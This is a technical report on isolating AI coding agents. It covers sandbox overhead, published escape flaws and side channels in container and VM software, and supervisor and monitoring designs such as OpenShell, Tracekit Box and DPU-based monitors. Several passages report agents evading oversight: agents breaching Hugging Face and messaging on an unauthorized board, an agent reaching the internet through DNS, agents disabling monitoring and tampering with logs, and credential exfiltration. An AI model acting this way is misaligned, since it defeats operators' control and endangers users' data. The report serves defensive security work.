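Suppose an agent takes 600 seconds to finish a task. It spends 480 seconds waiting for the language model and 120 seconds running tools, including 24 seconds in system calls. If a sandbox makes system calls take three times as long, those 24 seconds become 72 and the task takes 648 seconds, or 8% longer.

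If a task takes *T* seconds and spends *s* of them in system calls, a sandbox that makes those calls take *k* times as long adds (*k* − 1) × *s* seconds, a relative increase of (*k* − 1) × *s* / *T*. Waiting for the model increases *T* but not *s*, so a slow sandbox can go unnoticed.

Now suppose the agent spends most of its time compiling a large program. It waits only 120 seconds for the model and runs tools for 480 seconds, 192 of them in system calls.

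| | Ordinary task | Build-heavy task |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting for the model | 480 s | 120 s |
| Calculation | 96 s | 288 s |
| System calls, three times slower | 72 s instead of 24 s | 576 s instead of 192 s |
| Total | 648 s | 984 s |
| Increase | 8% | 64% |

The threefold slowdown is an assumption, and the real figure varies with the system call. If system calls were ten times slower, the ordinary task would take 816 seconds, an increase of 36%. The table implies that the build-heavy task spends 1.8 times as long on tools, which is near the lower end of the range measured for gVisor's kernel build.

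The ordinary task also matches the work of real agents fairly well. *AgentCgroup* (2026) measured 144 coding tasks with a median length of about eight minutes. After start-up, tools took up an average of 19.8% of the time with Anthropic's Haiku model and 34.9% with GLM, another language model. In individual tasks, the share ranged from 0% to 86%, so the averages are a poor guide to the worst cases.

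In the same measurements, preparing the container and the agent took 31–48% of the total time, more than the tools took. An operator who wants faster agents would do well to look at preparation time before the overhead of each system call.

### A fleet of 1,000 sandboxes

In a large fleet, start-up time matters less than other overheads. If 1,000 agents each use one sandbox for a 600-second task, the operator starts fewer than two sandboxes a second. At the 2025 start-up times, about three Kata sandboxes would be starting at any moment, compared with one Docker container, a difference hardly anyone would notice.

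Starting a fresh sandbox for every command changes this. If each agent runs a command every ten seconds, the fleet needs 100 new sandboxes a second. At any moment, about 190 Kata sandboxes would be starting, compared with 57 Docker containers, all using processor time and memory before running any command. The real gap could be wider, because the published times come from a server that was not starting dozens of sandboxes at once.

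Memory may limit the fleet sooner. *Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (2026) found that coding tools used an average of 2–73 MB, depending on the task, which is 2–73 GB for 1,000 agents. Assuming each virtual machine needs an extra 100 MB for its own kernel, system programs and VMM, 1,000 of them would need an extra 100 GB, more than the tools themselves use. The choice of VMM alone can make a difference of that size. Based on 2020 figures from Agache and colleagues, 1,000 copies of Firecracker would need about 3 GB and 1,000 copies of QEMU about 131 GB, not counting the guest kernels.

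Short bursts of activity, in which the same coding tools peaked at 9–156 MB, add to the problem. When a program in a container frees memory, the host can immediately give it to another container. A guest kernel normally keeps freed memory for later use, as Anjali and Swift observed with Firecracker. Unless the operator has set up a way to reclaim that memory, each microVM can keep holding as much as it used at its peak, so the operator has to plan for the sum of the peaks instead of the average.

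## Escapes and side channels

Hostile code can get past a sandbox in two ways. In an *escape*, it exploits a bug in the software that enforces the boundary and gains control of something outside. Through a *side channel*, it learns secrets from hardware it shares with other programs, even though the boundary works as designed.

*AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) collects the published flaws in five programs that isolate agents' code. Eleven flaws from the two years to 20 May 2026 have a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a security flaw.

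| Program | Published flaws | Could affect the host | Leaked information about the host | Stayed inside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| runc | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| gVisor | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Firecracker | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| libkrun | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody had published a complete attack for two of the seven flaws that could affect the host, one in Firecracker and one in Cloud Hypervisor. libkrun's count of zero is weak evidence of its safety, because its developers do not run a fuzzer (a tool that tests software with random input) and no academic study has examined it. Andronchik and Lokhmakov therefore leave it out of their ranking. A project can also publish more flaws simply because more people are looking for them.

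### Container runtimes

On 5 November 2025, runc's developers disclosed three escapes: CVE-2025-31133, CVE-2025-52565 and CVE-2025-52881. All three concerned how runc sets up a container's mounts and `/proc`, the virtual file system through which Linux reports its state and accepts some settings. Because runc does this work with the host's privileges, a hostile container that interfered with the set-up could make runc's actions affect the host. This takes an attacker from level 1 to level 3 without a kernel bug.

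The developers released fixes the same day. Docker's own packages included them, but Ubuntu considered the changes too intrusive to add to the runc package in its archive, so operators who installed that package kept the flaws.

At least three older runc flaws, with CVE numbers from 2019 and 2023, had a similar cause. Andronchik and Lokhmakov classify 13 of runc's 16 published flaws as escapes. The fourth recent flaw, CVE-2024-45310, gave an attacker only limited access to the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov's two-year count starts too late to include CVE-2024-21626, another runc flaw from 2024.

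Configuration can weaken a container even when runc has no flaw. Andronchik and Lokhmakov tested a version of Daytona, a product for running AI-generated code, that started its containers in Docker's privileged mode. This mode turns off Docker's usual seccomp filter and AppArmor, a Linux system for restricting what programs can access. Operators could not turn them back on without changing Daytona's source code.

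### The shared kernel and KVM

Linux itself received about 3,500 CVE numbers in the same two years. The total is a poor measure of danger because many of those flaws are in drivers and features that a given server never uses.

Two flaws that apply directly to containers, CVE-2024-50264 and CVE-2025-21756, were in the kernel's vsock code. Both are *use-after-free* errors, in which the kernel keeps using memory after releasing it. Such an error can let an ordinary program take over the kernel it runs on, which is the host's kernel in a container but only the guest's in a microVM. gVisor largely avoids both flaws because the Sentry does not pass vsock calls to the host.

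Updating the host's kernel fixes a kernel flaw for containers. A microVM has its own kernel, which the operator must update separately, and restoring an old snapshot brings back the old kernel.

Andronchik and Lokhmakov also tested which of 14 kernel features used in past attacks were available to code in five sandbox products. gVisor offered 5 and E2B, which uses Firecracker, offered 7. Daytona and Microsandbox, which uses libkrun, each offered 11, and Arrakis, which uses Cloud Hypervisor, offered 12. These counts make Arrakis look worse than an ordinary container, which is misleading because most of the features available in a microVM run in the guest's kernel, while those available in a container run in the host's.

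Programs in an Arrakis guest could use KVM to create their own virtual machines without administrator rights. To support this nested virtualization, the host's KVM has to do more complicated work for the guest, which gives an attacker more code to search for flaws. Operators can turn it off if their agents don't need virtual machines. Andronchik and Lokhmakov included KVM's flaws in the Linux total without classifying them, so their count doesn't show how common escapes through KVM are.

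### gVisor

The only published gVisor flaw that they classify as an escape is CVE-2018-16359, from the year gVisor was released. The seccomp filter around the Sentry allowed a system call that an attacker could use to rename files on the host. The mistake was small, but it shows how much gVisor depends on the filter once an attacker controls the Sentry.

The three recent flaws were less serious. In CVE-2024-10026, gVisor's weak method of generating some values leaked a local network address and an identifier that stays the same until the machine restarts. CVE-2024-10603 also leaked information about the host, and CVE-2025-2713 let a process gain extra privileges inside the sandbox. This record is consistent with gVisor's two-kernel design, though it covers only published flaws in gVisor itself.

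### Device emulation in VMMs

Until 2026, Andronchik and Lokhmakov assumed that Firecracker had no published escape. Two flaws published that year changed that, one in the jailer (described below) and one in the VMM's device code. AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (April 2026) describes the device flaw as an out-of-bounds write, in which a program writes outside the memory set aside for some data. The flaw was in an optional feature that presents virtual devices to the guest over PCI, the usual way to connect devices to a computer.

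An attacker with administrator rights in the guest could crash the VMM and might be able to run code on the host. Running code required further conditions, such as a custom guest kernel or particular snapshot settings. Many ordinary programs can't meet these conditions, but an attacker who has taken over the guest kernel may be able to meet the first. The attacker's code would then run inside the Firecracker process, where the jailer's restrictions still apply if the operator uses them.

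AWS fixed the flaw in versions 1.14.4 and 1.15.1 and credited Anthropic with reporting it. AWS said the flaw affected none of its own services. Operators could also turn off the PCI feature, which somewhat reduced disk and network speed.

Cloud Hypervisor's first published escape, CVE-2026-45782, followed on 14 May. It was a use-after-free error in the virtual disk and affected the default configuration. According to the project's advisory, an attacker could use it to run code in the VMM and escape to the host. A member of the security team at Qubes OS, an operating system built around virtual machines, reported the flaw, and an engineer at Meta fixed it.

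Operators receive such fixes only when their sandbox product updates its VMM. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found delays from zero to more than 471 days. In May 2026, self-hosted E2B used Firecracker 1.14.1 by default, which has the PCI flaw, although the flaw matters only if PCI support is on. Arrakis was using a Cloud Hypervisor version selected in February 2025, 15 months before the fix for the disk flaw.

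In March 2025, Broadcom patched several flaws that allowed escapes from virtual machines in VMware ESXi, a large commercial hypervisor, according to SecurityWeek's *Enhancing Data Center Security Without Sacrificing Performance*. The article calls them zero-days, meaning that the developer had no fix ready when the flaws became known or attackers began using them. It cites them to argue for moving security software to DPUs, since security software inside a virtual machine could not stop an attack on the hypervisor underneath.

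### Helper programs with host privileges

A sandbox also depends on programs that set it up or supply its files, such as Firecracker's jailer. In CVE-2026-1386, a symbolic link (a file that redirects to another location) could cause the jailer to overwrite a file on the host. Calling this an escape, as Andronchik and Lokhmakov do, seems too strong for the usual setup, because the jailer runs before the guest starts, so an attacker would need some other way to put the link in place.

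The Kata Containers flaw in shared directories, described earlier, is a clearer example of an escape through a helper. The guest could send file names and links to a host program while the sandbox was running. In both flaws, as in several of runc's, a privileged program follows a path to the wrong place.

### What small VMMs and memory-safe languages prevent

Flaws of this kind can occur in any programming language. runc is written in Go and the jailer in Rust, and both languages prevent most memory errors. But neither prevents a program from opening a different file from the one its developer intended, because doing so is a valid operation.

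Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor are also written in Rust, yet in 2026 each had a memory error that could lead to an escape. A VMM must use memory that the guest can change at any time, and it passes memory addresses to the host's kernel, which may use them after the VMM has started other work. Rust's checks do not fully cover either situation, so developers must write some of this code without them. Rust still greatly reduces the amount of code in which a memory error can occur, a substantial benefit in a program with tens of thousands of lines.

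Leaving out a device removes every flaw in its code. Firecracker has no emulated graphics card, so no guest can attack one. The PCI flaw supports this approach, since it affected only operators who had turned on an extra feature. But every useful sandbox needs some way to exchange data, and Cloud Hypervisor's flaw was in its disk device, which few operators could do without.

Small interfaces also tend to grow. Firecracker's filter allowed 24 host system calls in AWS's 2020 paper and 55 in Andronchik and Lokhmakov's test. gVisor's filter grew from about 53 to 84 over a similar period. The researchers may have counted slightly differently, but operators should not assume the old figures still describe the software they run.

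### How a correct boundary can leak

None of these precautions prevents side channels. Programs on the same processor share its *caches*, small fast memories that hold copies of recently used data. Reading from a cache is much faster than reading from main memory. If a secret affects which data a program uses, it also affects what is in the cache. Another program can sometimes work out the secret by timing its own memory reads. Page tables don't prevent this because the second program never reads the first program's memory.

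Branch predictors can make such leaks much worse. When a program reaches a branch, the data that determines which path to take is often not yet available. The branch predictor predicts the path from past behaviour, and the processor starts executing it before the data arrives, which is called speculative execution. If the prediction was wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces of the work can remain in the cache.

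Suppose a program checks that a position is within a list before reading the item there. After many valid requests, the processor may predict that the next one is valid too. If it isn't, the processor can briefly read memory beyond the list and leave a trace that depends on what was there, even though the program's check and official result are both correct. Spectre attacks exploit this behavior. In some variants, an attacker's program influences the predictions made for another program that uses the same predictor. Zhu and Biondi (2025) warn in *Exploiting Inaccurate Branch History in Side-Channel Attacks* that any shared predictor can expose data in this way if the processor does not properly separate or clear the predictor's records.

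*Microarchitectural data sampling* (MDS) is a related group of attacks on the small buffers that hold data as it moves through a processor core. On affected processors, an attacker could use speculative execution to obtain data that another program had left in a buffer. A virtual machine doesn't automatically prevent these attacks, because its guest shares cores with other software on the machine.

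Two hostile programs can communicate through shared hardware if one deliberately creates a pattern that the other detects. This is called a *covert channel*, and it could let an agent send data out of a sandbox that has no network connection. Abdollahi and colleagues report that agents have used both side channels and covert channels to bypass isolation, and they do not claim that their design eliminates either.

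Some sandboxes reveal more than others about the hardware they run on. Andronchik and Lokhmakov ran 28 checks for information about the host and found ten leaks in Daytona's containers, two in gVisor, one in Arrakis and none in E2B or Microsandbox. The containers showed the processor's model and the version of its microcode, the low-level software that manufacturers update to fix processor flaws. An attacker can use these details, together with the kernel version, to judge which side channels are likely to work.

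### Firecracker's protection in 2023

AWS intended Firecracker to protect customers from side channels as well as escapes. Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues tested this in *Microarchitectural Security of AWS Firecracker VMM for Serverless Cloud Platforms* (2023), using a server with an Intel Skylake 4114 processor and Linux 5.10. They ran existing demonstration attacks directly on the server, within single microVMs and between two microVMs, using Firecracker 1.0.0 and 1.4.0. The attacker controlled programs in a microVM but not its kernel, and so was weaker than the attacker AWS assumes.

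The results were the same for both versions of Firecracker. The table shows what happened when the researchers turned off simultaneous multithreading (SMT).

| Attack | Result in Firecracker | Effect of turning off SMT alone |
|---|---|---|
| Medusa, a form of MDS | 5 of 6 combinations leaked with protections off | Stopped 1 of the 5 |
| RIDL and other MDS attacks | 7 demonstrations were suitable for testing | Stopped 5 of the 7 |
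| Spectre-PHT, which misleads predictions about decisions | Leaked between microVMs with recommended protections on | Did not stop it |
| Spectre-BTB, which misleads predictions about jumps | Leaked between microVMs with recommended protections on | Stopped it |
| Spectre-RSB, which misleads predictions about returns | No leak with recommended protections on | Not needed |

One Medusa combination leaked data between microVMs but not between ordinary programs on the server. Weissman and colleagues suggest that the way virtual machines translate memory addresses caused this leak. Linux could stop it by clearing the processor's buffers when switching between programs. AWS's recommendations did not mention this setting, although most Linux distributions turn it on by default. Enabling it on the host stopped four of the five Medusa leaks, and stopping the fifth also required turning off SMT.

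Spectre-PHT is more worrying because it still leaked data when the two microVMs took turns on a single thread. Turning off SMT stops two programs from using a core at the same time, but the branch predictor's records can remain when the core switches from one program to the next.

These results do not mean that an attacker could easily steal data from AWS Lambda, because the demonstrations used victim programs that researchers had written to be vulnerable. For the Spectre tests between microVMs, Weissman and colleagues also turned off address randomization, which normally makes a target harder to locate. The Spectre-BTB leak may have come from a Linux bug that disabled one of the protections. The researchers found the faulty code in their kernel but did not report repeating the test with the bug fixed.

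AWS said that additional measures protected its services. It agreed that Firecracker needs secure kernels and up-to-date microcode to prevent such leaks, and planned to revise its recommendations. Operators who install Firecracker also have to supply those protections.

### VMScape

Linux already cleared or restricted the branch predictor when a guest returned control to KVM. This protected KVM, which runs in the host's kernel, but in September 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich showed that it did not protect VMMs such as QEMU, which run as ordinary programs. A hostile guest could influence the predictor, and after a VM exit the processor could make predictions based on what the guest had left there while running the VMM. *VMScape* (Graf, Rüegge and colleagues, 2026) presented the full work in May 2026.

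The researchers found weaknesses of this kind in AMD processors from Zen 1 to Zen 5 and in Intel's Coffee Lake, according to their abstract, reproduced by Semiconductor Engineering. In the main demonstration, a guest on a Zen 4 server read the memory of an unmodified QEMU at 32 bytes a second and obtained keys for encrypting and decrypting a disk.

At that speed, reading a gigabyte would take about a year. A key is much smaller, so the attacker only needs to find it. Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* puts the time to recover the secret at about 18 minutes. Many coding tasks finish sooner, but an agent in a long session would have plenty of time. The risk is greatest if the VMM's process holds passwords or keys that the workload should not see.

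The demonstration targeted QEMU. Firecracker also runs as an ordinary program on the host and needs the same protection from the kernel, though its smaller size probably gives an attacker less code to work with. The Linux kernel documentation now lists more affected processors than the abstract does, including some Intel Skylake and Cascade Lake models, Alder Lake and newer models, and Hygon processors.

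Linux's fix clears the branch predictor after a guest has run and before the VMM resumes. It skips this step if KVM handles the exit and returns directly to the guest. The overhead is therefore highest when the guest and the VMM switch frequently, according to Tenable's *CVE-2025-40300*. An agent that constantly uses an emulated disk will slow down more than one that is calculating.

Linux Adictos puts the original fix's typical slowdown at about 1%. Pawan Gupta, a Linux developer, later proposed clearing only recent branch history on processors where that is enough. In network tests that used the host kernel to move data, the original fix changed speed by between −4.3% and +0.4%, and the replacement by between −2.2% and +1.0%. Some of these differences are probably measurement noise, since neither fix should make a network faster.

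Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* (2025) states that existing mitigations can address the problem on Intel processors and that Intel engineers worked with Linux developers to apply them. Operators must still install the updated kernel, and some must consider SMT separately. Linux issues a warning if SMT is on and the processor does not adequately separate the predictions of its two threads.

### Sharing cores, or not

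Turning off SMT is the simplest way to stop two sandboxes from using one core at the same time. Weissman and colleagues estimate that this can reduce a processor's computing power by up to 30%, so a cloud company has to buy more servers to serve the same number of customers. Because sandboxes still take turns on each core, the kernel must also clear buffers and predictors when it switches between them.

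*Core scheduling* keeps SMT on but controls which programs can share a core. The operator assigns programs to groups, and Linux lets both threads of a core run at once only if their programs belong to the same group. If every sandbox has its own group, a microVM with two virtual processors can use both threads of a core. A microVM with one virtual processor will often leave the other thread idle, which loses much of the benefit of SMT. The operator could put several agents in one group to recover the lost speed, but those agents could then attack each other through the shared core.

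Reserving whole cores for each sandbox also prevents sandboxes from taking turns on the same core. This is practical for virtual machines that run for months, but wasteful for agents. In the *AgentCgroup* measurements, tools ran for an average of 20–35% of the time after start-up, so a core reserved for one agent would be idle for most of a task. Sandboxes on different cores may also still share a larger cache.

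A dedicated host goes further by giving one customer an entire server. Other customers' programs cannot share its caches or predictors, so the customer can keep SMT on without exposing data to them. The customer pays for the whole server, even while its agents are waiting for a model to respond. If a company runs many people's agents on that server, one person's compromised agent could still try to read another person's data. To prevent this, the company would need separate servers for people whose data must stay apart, or the same protections between sandboxes that a cloud provider uses.

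## Controlling network, files and credentials from outside the sandbox

Suppose an operator gives an agent its own server and a sandbox with no flaws or side channels, then asks it to fix a failing test and submit the change for review. The agent needs a network connection to install packages and reach its language model, a folder it can write to, and a token (a password for programs) to upload its work. A compromised workload can send the source code to a stranger over that connection, put a harmful command in a build file that a developer later runs, or use the token to delete other people's work. The kernel permits all of this because the operator granted the access. In Anthropic's internal exercise, described earlier, Claude Code sent out a user's cloud credentials without breaking any boundary.

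Operators can limit such harm by placing a program outside the sandbox, between the workload and everything it can reach. *Egress control* restricts which outside addresses the workload can contact. A *credential proxy* holds the real passwords and tokens and adds them to approved requests, so the workload never has them. A *supervisor* does both, checking requests against a policy and holding the credentials.

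### Which layer failed in the 2026 incidents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of hacking skills. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, investigated the attack and found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized board (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026). The controls on communication had therefore failed, whether or not a kernel flaw also contributed.

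Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had broken into three real organizations during security tests. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026) attributes the breaches to misconfigured tests.

On 20 September, an OpenAI agent in a training run contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). It used DNS, the system that translates internet names into numerical addresses. Ghosh (2026) writes in *Tracekit Box* that OpenAI's network filter did not cover this route.

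In at least two of these cases, the reported fault was in the configuration or the network filter. Kernel boundaries still matter, because code has also escaped from containers and virtual machines, as described earlier. Abdollahi and colleagues report that audits found some agents had disabled monitoring and tampered with logs, which is a good reason to keep records outside the sandbox too.

### The parts of OpenShell

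OpenShell is NVIDIA's open-source software for running agents under such controls. Version 0.1.0 was part of a platform that NVIDIA launched in September 2026, along with NVIDIA Sentry, which monitors agents from a separate processor.

People manage OpenShell through its *gateway*, which stores policies and credentials and starts and removes sandboxes. For each sandbox, the gateway arranges for a supervisor to run outside it. The sandbox is a container or virtual machine that holds the workload and a small unprivileged process. Abdollahi and colleagues call this process the *broker*, while NVIDIA's *Architecture* treats it as part of the sandbox. The broker starts the agent and passes its network requests to the supervisor, but it makes no policy decisions and holds no credentials that an attacker could use elsewhere.

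An *outer fence* blocks every network route out of the sandbox except the channel to the supervisor. The broker runs beside hostile code, but a workload that got around the broker would still have no direct route to the internet. With Docker, OpenShell turns off networking in the workload's container, and with a virtual machine, it leaves out the network card. On Kubernetes, it relies on network rules, which work only if the operator has installed a network plugin that enforces them.

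NVIDIA's *How OpenShell Works* describes an earlier design in which the supervisor ran inside every sandbox, rather than outside, and started the agent as a restricted child process. An attacker who gained full control of a sandbox would also have controlled its supervisor and obtained any credentials the supervisor held.

In the current design, the agent cannot start until the supervisor confirms that the boundary is in place. If the supervisor disconnects, the broker freezes the agent. If the supervisor does not reconnect within a limited time, the software running the sandbox ends the workload.

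### One HTTPS request, from trap to reply

Suppose an agent runs a Python script that reads a list of open issues from GitHub. The operator has allowed Python to contact `api.github.com`, and the script has a placeholder instead of a token. The request goes through these steps:

1. The script makes a system call to open a connection. A seccomp filter traps the call and hands it to the broker.
2. The broker identifies the program that made the call from the kernel's process records, then sends the request to the supervisor over an encrypted channel.
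3. The supervisor compares the destination, port and program with the policy, and refuses the connection if no entry matches. It also looks up the destination's numerical address itself. It always blocks some addresses, including the one where cloud providers offer information about a server, sometimes with credentials.
4. The script begins an encrypted session. The supervisor answers in GitHub's place, using a certificate that OpenShell has told the sandbox's programs to trust, so it can decrypt the request.
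5. The supervisor checks the request against any rules for that service. A rule might let the script read issues but not create them.
6. The supervisor checks that the placeholder is valid for this host, port and path, and replaces it with the real token.
7. The supervisor sends the request to GitHub over its own encrypted connection and relays the reply to the script.

If the workload sends the placeholder to another site, the recipient gets a useless string. But a compromised workload can still use the real token through the supervisor for anything the policy allows. The credential proxy is valuable because it prevents theft of the token, and a stolen token would keep working after the operator shut down the sandbox.

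The rules in the fifth step are weaker by default than they may appear. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell Security Best Practices for Controls, Risks, and Configuration Guidance*, OpenShell accepts any HTTP method and path at an allowed destination unless the operator names a protocol to inspect. Even with request rules in place, the default setting only records violations and forwards the requests. NVIDIA recommends using this setting to test the rules before switching to enforcement. If the operator forgot to switch, an agent could still delete data despite a rule against it.

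Rules that let only approved programs connect to the network have a similar gap. OpenShell records a cryptographic fingerprint of each approved program when it first runs and blocks connections if the file changes later. This stops a workload from replacing an approved program with another one. But if the approved program is Python, every script the agent writes can use Python's network permission.

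Some programs accept only a particular certificate, so they fail when the supervisor answers in a service's place. The operator can turn off decryption for that service, but then OpenShell cannot inspect requests to it or replace placeholders in them.

### Files and requests for more access

OpenShell controls file access with Landlock, inside the kernel that runs the workload. By default, the workload can read system directories but can write only to its working directory and `/tmp`. If OpenShell cannot apply a basic set of rules that hide its own private files, it will not start the agent. It may skip some of the operator's extra rules with a warning, unless the operator makes them compulsory.

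As with SideKernel's shared folder, none of these rules stops the workload from leaving harmful code in a folder where it may write.

An agent that lacks access to a service can propose a change to its policy. OpenShell's *policy prover* uses formal logic to work out what the change would allow. NVIDIA's examples of changes the prover flags include new uses of a credential and new HTTP methods. Flagged changes cannot be approved automatically. According to NVIDIA's *OpenShell*, the prover can either prove that the permissions it models stay within a limit set by the operator or give a specific action that would exceed it. This is stronger evidence than a reviewer's impression of a long policy file, but it still depends on the operator having chosen a sensible limit.

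### What survives a hostile kernel or host

The protection a policy gives depends on how the operator runs the sandbox. The last column below follows from NVIDIA's description and assumes that Docker, Podman and Kubernetes start ordinary containers.

| Sandbox | Where the supervisor runs | How OpenShell blocks direct connections | If the workload takes over its kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Docker or Podman | In its own container | No networking in the workload's container | The host falls, and the supervisor with it |
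| Kubernetes | In its own pod | Network rules | The workload's server falls; a supervisor on another server may survive |
| Virtual machine | As a process on the host | No network card in the guest | File rules fail, but the supervisor and its network controls remain |

A virtual machine is the strongest of these. An attacker who controlled the guest kernel (level 2) could switch off Landlock and take over the broker. The attacker could then report any program as the source of a request, so the whole workload could use a permission meant only for `git`. The supervisor would still enforce rules about destinations and requests and hold the real credentials. The attacker could also ignore the broker's order to freeze, but would have no network connection while the supervisor was unavailable.

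An attacker who compromises the host (level 3) also compromises nearly everything else on it. The supervisor runs there as an ordinary process, so the attacker could read credentials from its memory, change its decisions, falsify its logs and give the workload a direct network connection. The attacker could do the same to every other supervisor on that host.

A gateway on a different machine would limit the damage. A supervisor's gateway token works for only one sandbox, and the supervisor cannot renew it once the operator deletes that sandbox. The operator would still have to cancel any stolen service credentials with their issuer, such as GitHub. Abdollahi and colleagues address the underlying weakness by moving OpenShell's supervisor into a separate protected virtual machine.

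NVIDIA's *How to Govern Autonomous Agents in Enterprise AI Factories* instead recommends giving each user a virtual machine and running OpenShell inside it. Network controls outside the machine block all but approved destinations, and a person must approve actions such as merging code. An attacker who took over the virtual machine's kernel would also control the parts of OpenShell inside the machine, including any supervisor. The network controls outside would still restrict where data could go, but less precisely than OpenShell's rules for individual requests.

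### NVIDIA's adversarial test

NVIDIA tested OpenShell by having AI agents try to gain write access to a protected GitHub repository. Biometric Update's *Nvidia adds identity and delegated authority controls for AI agents* reports ten 30-minute sessions and two 2-hour sessions. An AI reviewer made 416 decisions and wrongly approved one malformed proposal that included write access. OpenShell rejected the resulting policy before it took effect, and no agent wrote to the repository.

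The wrong approval is the most informative result because a second check caught a mistake that the first had let through. It is less reassuring than it could be, because Biometric Update doesn't explain why OpenShell rejected the policy. If OpenShell rejected it only because the proposal was malformed, a well-formed proposal with the same permission might have succeeded.

Twelve sessions are too few to establish that success is rare. Even if agents succeeded in 22% of such sessions, twelve failures in a row would happen about one time in twenty. The 416 decisions were not independent attacks, since an agent probably made several related proposals in one session, and some proposals may have been harmless. Real attackers can also keep trying for longer than two hours, and persistence helped attackers in the Gray Swan benchmark.

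NVIDIA chose the target and time limit for this test of its own product. The reported goal was to obtain a permission, so the result gives little information about whether an agent could break out through the kernel or the VMM. It is reasonable evidence that OpenShell's approval process withstands a few hours of pressure.

According to ITPro's *Nvidia unveils safety platform that could have stopped Hugging Face attack*, NVIDIA vice president Justin Boitano told reporters that the company's safety platform could have stopped the Hugging Face breach if AI laboratories had used it for their evaluations. This is plausible, since a policy that blocks unlisted destinations would have made the agents' communication much harder. But it assumes that the laboratory would have written the policy correctly, and skilled teams make mistakes, as Anthropic's misconfigured tests show. NVIDIA also has a commercial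 interest in the claim and has since bought Hugging Face.

### Tracekit Box

Tracekit Box, an open-source system from October 2026, focuses more on keeping evidence. It runs each job in a Firecracker microVM that has no network card and communicates with the host only through vsock. One port carries commands into the guest, another carries outgoing connections, and the third delivers the start-up settings once. A separate program on the host, the *signer*, approves or refuses each command from the host, each outgoing connection and each changed file. It signs a record of every decision, and if it stops responding, Box allows no more commands or connections.

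The guest cannot make DNS queries, so the host looks up names for it. The host looks up an unlisted name only after the signer and a person have approved the connection, because the name itself could carry data to whoever runs the domain's DNS server. This closes the route that OpenAI's filter had left open.

According to NVIDIA's current documentation, OpenShell lets an agent use credentials that stay outside the sandbox. SideKernel does the same with a developer's Claude credentials. Ghosh, however, reports knowing of no existing agent sandbox with this feature. Box is more distinctive in how it handles files. It gives the guest a copy of the project without its credential files. When the job ends, the agent's changes come back as a patch, and the signer checks every file in it before Box changes the original project. The operator must explicitly approve any files that could run commands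 automatically, such as automated build settings.

This is safer than SideKernel's shared folder, where changes reach the developer's Mac immediately. But harmful code can also be in an ordinary source file, so someone still has to review the patch before running it.

Ghosh tested Box on 26 October with 13 scripted checks, and it passed them all in 28.5 seconds, including the time to download the image and start the microVM. It blocked an attempt to reach a cloud provider's metadata address in 0.08 seconds, completed a request with a replaced credential in 0.10 seconds and installed a Python package in 2.25 seconds. Ghosh ran no comparison without Box, so these times don't measure its overhead. No capable agent has yet tried to escape from Box in a published test.

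In a separate demonstration, Box produced 102 signed records, covering 7 commands and 39 connections that the signer had ruled on. Box held one connection to an unlisted site for approval, but nobody approved it and the attempt failed. It refused a connection to the metadata address outright.

A signature lets anyone check later whether a record has been altered, but not whether it was true when signed, because whoever controls the signing key can sign a false record. In all the published runs, the signer ran under the same account and on the same host as Box's main program. Firecracker also ran under that account, without its jailer, so an attacker who escaped through the VMM might be able to reach both the real credentials and the signing key. Ghosh suggests having a witness on another machine countersign the records, which would expose any later rewriting of those the witness had already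 seen.

The records also cover only what crosses the boundary, so a script that starts a hundred programs inside the guest may appear as a single approved command.

Testing with random input found nine faults in Box, all since fixed. Six were in the network proxy, and the most serious could have let a real credential reach the wrong site while the record showed the right one. Like Box's proxy, OpenShell's supervisor has the difficult job of interpreting hostile requests while holding secrets. In the Anthropic case mentioned earlier, the part that failed was also a proxy, which Anthropic had written itself.

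### Permitted requests with harmful purposes

Suppose a support agent is allowed to post comments on a company's public GitHub page. One comment explains how to avoid a bug, and another gives the same explanation but adds a customer's home address. The same program sends both to the same host, with the same method, path and token. A supervisor could read the text, but to judge it, it would have to know whose address it was and whether the customer had agreed to publish it.

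An agent that is only allowed to read can still send data out, because it chooses some of the text in every request, if only the name of the page it wants. Box can block a known password even if it is encoded in one of several common ways. It has no comparable list of the ways an agent could reword a confidential plan.

Some permitted services will also pass data on to other sites. Ghosh gives the example of a service that downloads Go packages from whatever site the request names, so a workload could use it to reach a site that is not on the operator's list. NVIDIA warns that data could leave through any allowed destination, and Abdollahi and colleagues' guarantees do not cover the intent behind permitted actions.

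Another AI model can try to judge whether a request fits the task, but NVIDIA's AI reviewer made at least one mistake, and hostile text in a request could mislead such a model. People understand the purpose better but may not read carefully, as the high rate at which Claude Code users approve requests suggests. Operators therefore have to limit the damage a wrong decision can do. They can give the agent a short-lived token that works for only one repository. They can also divide the work, so that an agent reading customer records has no access to public websites and a second agent, without those records, does any web research.

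## Moving the monitor to a data processing unit

Operators can protect the security monitor from a hostile host by running it on a data processing unit (DPU), a network card with its own processor, memory and operating system. The server's network cable plugs into the card, so the host's traffic has to pass through the card even when hostile code controls the host's kernel.

### A second computer on the network card

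A DPU has general-purpose processor cores, usually Arm, and separate circuits that forward, filter and encrypt packets. NVIDIA's *RDG for DPF Zero Trust (DPF-ZT) with Argus DPU service* (2025), a deployment guide for its BlueField-3 card, gives the card's speed as 400 Gb/s. NVIDIA claims that the newer BlueField-4 can enforce network and file policies at up to 800 Gb/s.

When a program on the host sends a packet, the host's driver puts it in a queue in memory, and the card copies it out by direct memory access. The card's switching circuits then compare the packet's header with a table of rules written by software on the card. The circuits can pass the packet to the cable, drop it, or hand it to a program on the card's own cores. Most packets never reach the cores, so the card can keep up with a fast link.

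With these rules, an operator can build a *Layer 4 firewall*, which allows or blocks traffic based on address, port and connection state. It works on encrypted traffic because encrypting a message's content leaves the address on each packet visible. But it can't distinguish reading a file on GitHub from deleting one, since both requests go to the same address and port.

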